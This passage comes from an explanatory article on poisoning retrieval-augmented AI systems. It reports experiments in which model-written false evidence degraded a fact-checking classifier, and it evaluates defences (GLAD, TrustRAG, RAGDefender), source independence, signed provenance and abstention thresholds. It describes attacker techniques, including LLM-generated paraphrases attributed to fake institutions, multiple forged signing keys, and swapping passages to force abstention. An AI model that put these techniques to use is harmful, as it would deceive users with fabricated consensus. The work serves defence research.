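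These sentences made up 3.1% of one collection and 7.4% of the other, but up to 35.2% of the top retrieved sentences. Gemma had written them for those claims, so searches for the claims found them easily. In the worst case, F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative drop of 46.9%, on the six-label task, where the system did poorly even with clean evidence. On the three-label task, the largest drop was 15.2%. These results come from a single training run per setting, but averages over five runs show drops of 48% and 50% on the six-label task.

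Qazi and colleagues put the false sentences only into the training evidence, and the system checked the test claims against clean evidence. The lower scores therefore measure the damage from training on false evidence, not how often a false passage would mislead a properly trained classifier during use.

The researchers also propose a defence, GLAD, which retrieves 20 sentences and keeps the ten least suspicious. It gives each sentence two scores. One measures how far the sentence's embedding is, on average, from those of the other 19. The other measures how much its vocabulary differs from that of the largest group of similar sentences. After putting both on a scale from 0 to 1, GLAD averages them:

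suspicion = 0.5 × distance in meaning + 0.5 × difference in vocabulary

The next table compares GLAD's F1 with that of two older defences. TrustRAG sorts passages into two groups by meaning and removes the smaller one. RAGDefender, from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), also groups similar passages, but treats the densest group as potentially malicious. "Nomic" and "Qwen" are the embedding models used for retrieval.

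| Task and retriever | Clean | Poisoned | RAGDefender | TrustRAG | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.545 | 0.570 |
| Three labels, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| Six labels, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.201 | 0.236 |
| Six labels, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.239 |

GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the loss on the six-label task. It changed F1 by at most 0.012 on clean evidence, so an operator could leave it on permanently.

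GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the false sentences it retrieved, but discarding ten of 20 sentences at random would remove half of them. RAGDefender removed only 27% to 38%, and the vocabulary score alone removed 17% to 27%, so both tended to discard genuine evidence and keep the false sentences.

Qazi and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker knew nothing about GLAD. An attacker who knew about it could copy the vocabulary of genuine reports. GLAD also favors sentences that resemble the others, so if most sentences were false, it would tend to remove the genuine ones.

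### Why copies of one source are not independent confirmation

Voting, contradiction checks and GLAD all depend on agreement between passages. Agreement is weak evidence when the passages share an origin, as it is when the same attackers fake several signals together. If eight websites copy one press release, the release gets eight votes, and whoever wrote it controls all of them. In the ten-passage example, counting origins instead of pages would turn an 8-to-1 majority into a 1-to-1 tie.

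Even a small chance of copying greatly weakens apparent confirmation. Suppose a source reports a claim with a probability of 50% if it is true and 10% if it is false. One report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 5. Five independent reports multiply them by 5⁵, or 3,125. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five come from one origin, so that they stand or fall together. The multiplier becomes

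(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5⁵) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1⁵) ≈ 7.8

Five reports of a claim are worth little more than one if they may all have been copied from the same source. Five independent sources would rarely all make the same mistake, so if the claim is false, copying is by far the most likely reason the reports agree. Finding another 20 reports would help very little unless the agent could also show that they had different origins.

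Software can look for signs of copying, such as shared phrases, the same unusual error, or a chain of citations that leads back to one page. This works best on honest publishers, who copy openly. But an attacker can use a language model to rewrite one story in 20 styles and attribute it to 20 institutions, much as Gemma wrote five different objections to each true claim. A tight group of similar passages may be honest reports of one event or one attacker's variations on a lie, and TrustRAG and RAGDefender make opposite assumptions about such groups.

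Adding more AI agents doesn't make the evidence independent either, because agents that share a corrupted context can amplify the false material together, as *Cordon-MAS* (2026) warns. In one of Wang's experiments, four agents passed work along a chain, and the contamination rate rose from 40% to 75%. *Cordon-MAS* proposes converting raw text into structured claims before any agent acts on it. This removes hidden instructions more effectively than it removes false claims, since a false statement such as "Firm X has bought the supplier" can be copied into a database field unchanged.

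The best evidence that two sources are independent is usually a reason to think they learned the facts in different ways. To check whether the supplier was sold, an agent could compare the company register with what the supplier says when called on a known phone number. A thief would have to deceive or break into both sources to fake the sale.

### What signed records of origin add

A publisher can attach a digital signature to an article, photograph or document. Software can then verify that the holder of a particular key signed the content and that nobody has changed it since. The C2PA standard, for example, defines a signed record of a file's origin and edits.

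Signatures would help with two of the problems above. A thief couldn't forge a news agency's signature on an invented report of the sale without the agency's key. And if eight sites carried the same signed press release, software could trace the copies to one source and count them once.

A signature doesn't show that a document is true, any more than a signed package record shows that the code is safe. The thief could sign his own press release with his own key, and the signature would be valid. He could also create 20 publishers with 20 keys, so documents with different signatures may not come from independent sources. Someone has to verify who controls each key before counting it as a separate source. If he steals a publisher's key, he can sign documents as that publisher until it notices and cancels the key.

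If a site rewrites a signed report, the new text no longer matches the signature. The site may then publish it unsigned, which makes it look like a separate source. An agent also can't reject everything unsigned while most honest publishers don't sign. If 5% of honest pages and no malicious ones carried a signature, a missing signature would lower the odds that a page is honest by only 5%.

### When to abstain

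An agent should abstain when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of not answering. If p is the probability that its answer is right, W the cost of a wrong answer and S the cost of abstaining, it should answer only if

(1 − p) × W < S

Suppose a wrong payment would lose £4,200 and a phone call to the supplier costs £20 in staff time. The agent should pay without calling only if the chance of fraud is below about 0.5%. If a wrong answer about a shop's returns policy costs £5 and referring the customer to staff costs £2, the agent can accept a 40% chance of being wrong. With one confidence threshold for every task, an agent would therefore either make payments that are too risky or refer too many simple questions to staff.

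Abstaining is also sensible when all the evidence comes from one source with a stake in the claim, as with Germain's contest. Naming that source is more useful than only saying "I don't know", because the user can then see that independent evidence is missing.

Strict rules make a system withhold many correct answers. In the RealtimeQA test, 71% of RobustRAG's answers were correct, but the researchers could prove that the answer would withstand an attack in only 38% of cases. A system that answered only when it had such a proof would have withheld nearly half of its correct answers.

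Attackers can also exploit a system's caution to make it withhold a true answer. A deployed system has only the votes counted after any attack, so it can't determine whether a 5 to 4 result was originally 8 to 1. To rule out a change of winner by r false passages, it should answer only if the lead is greater than 2r. Guarding against two false passages therefore requires a lead of at least five votes. If an attacker replaces two of the eight passages for A, the result becomes 6 to 3 and the system abstains. That may be enough for a company that wants to hide a product recall.

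Reporting the disagreement and its sources would limit this damage, because the user could still learn that six of nine passages describe a recall. But it would give the false passages some influence again, as happened when chatbots cited Pravda sites as one side of a dispute. An agent that reports a conflict should therefore also say who published each version and whether any independent source has confirmed it.
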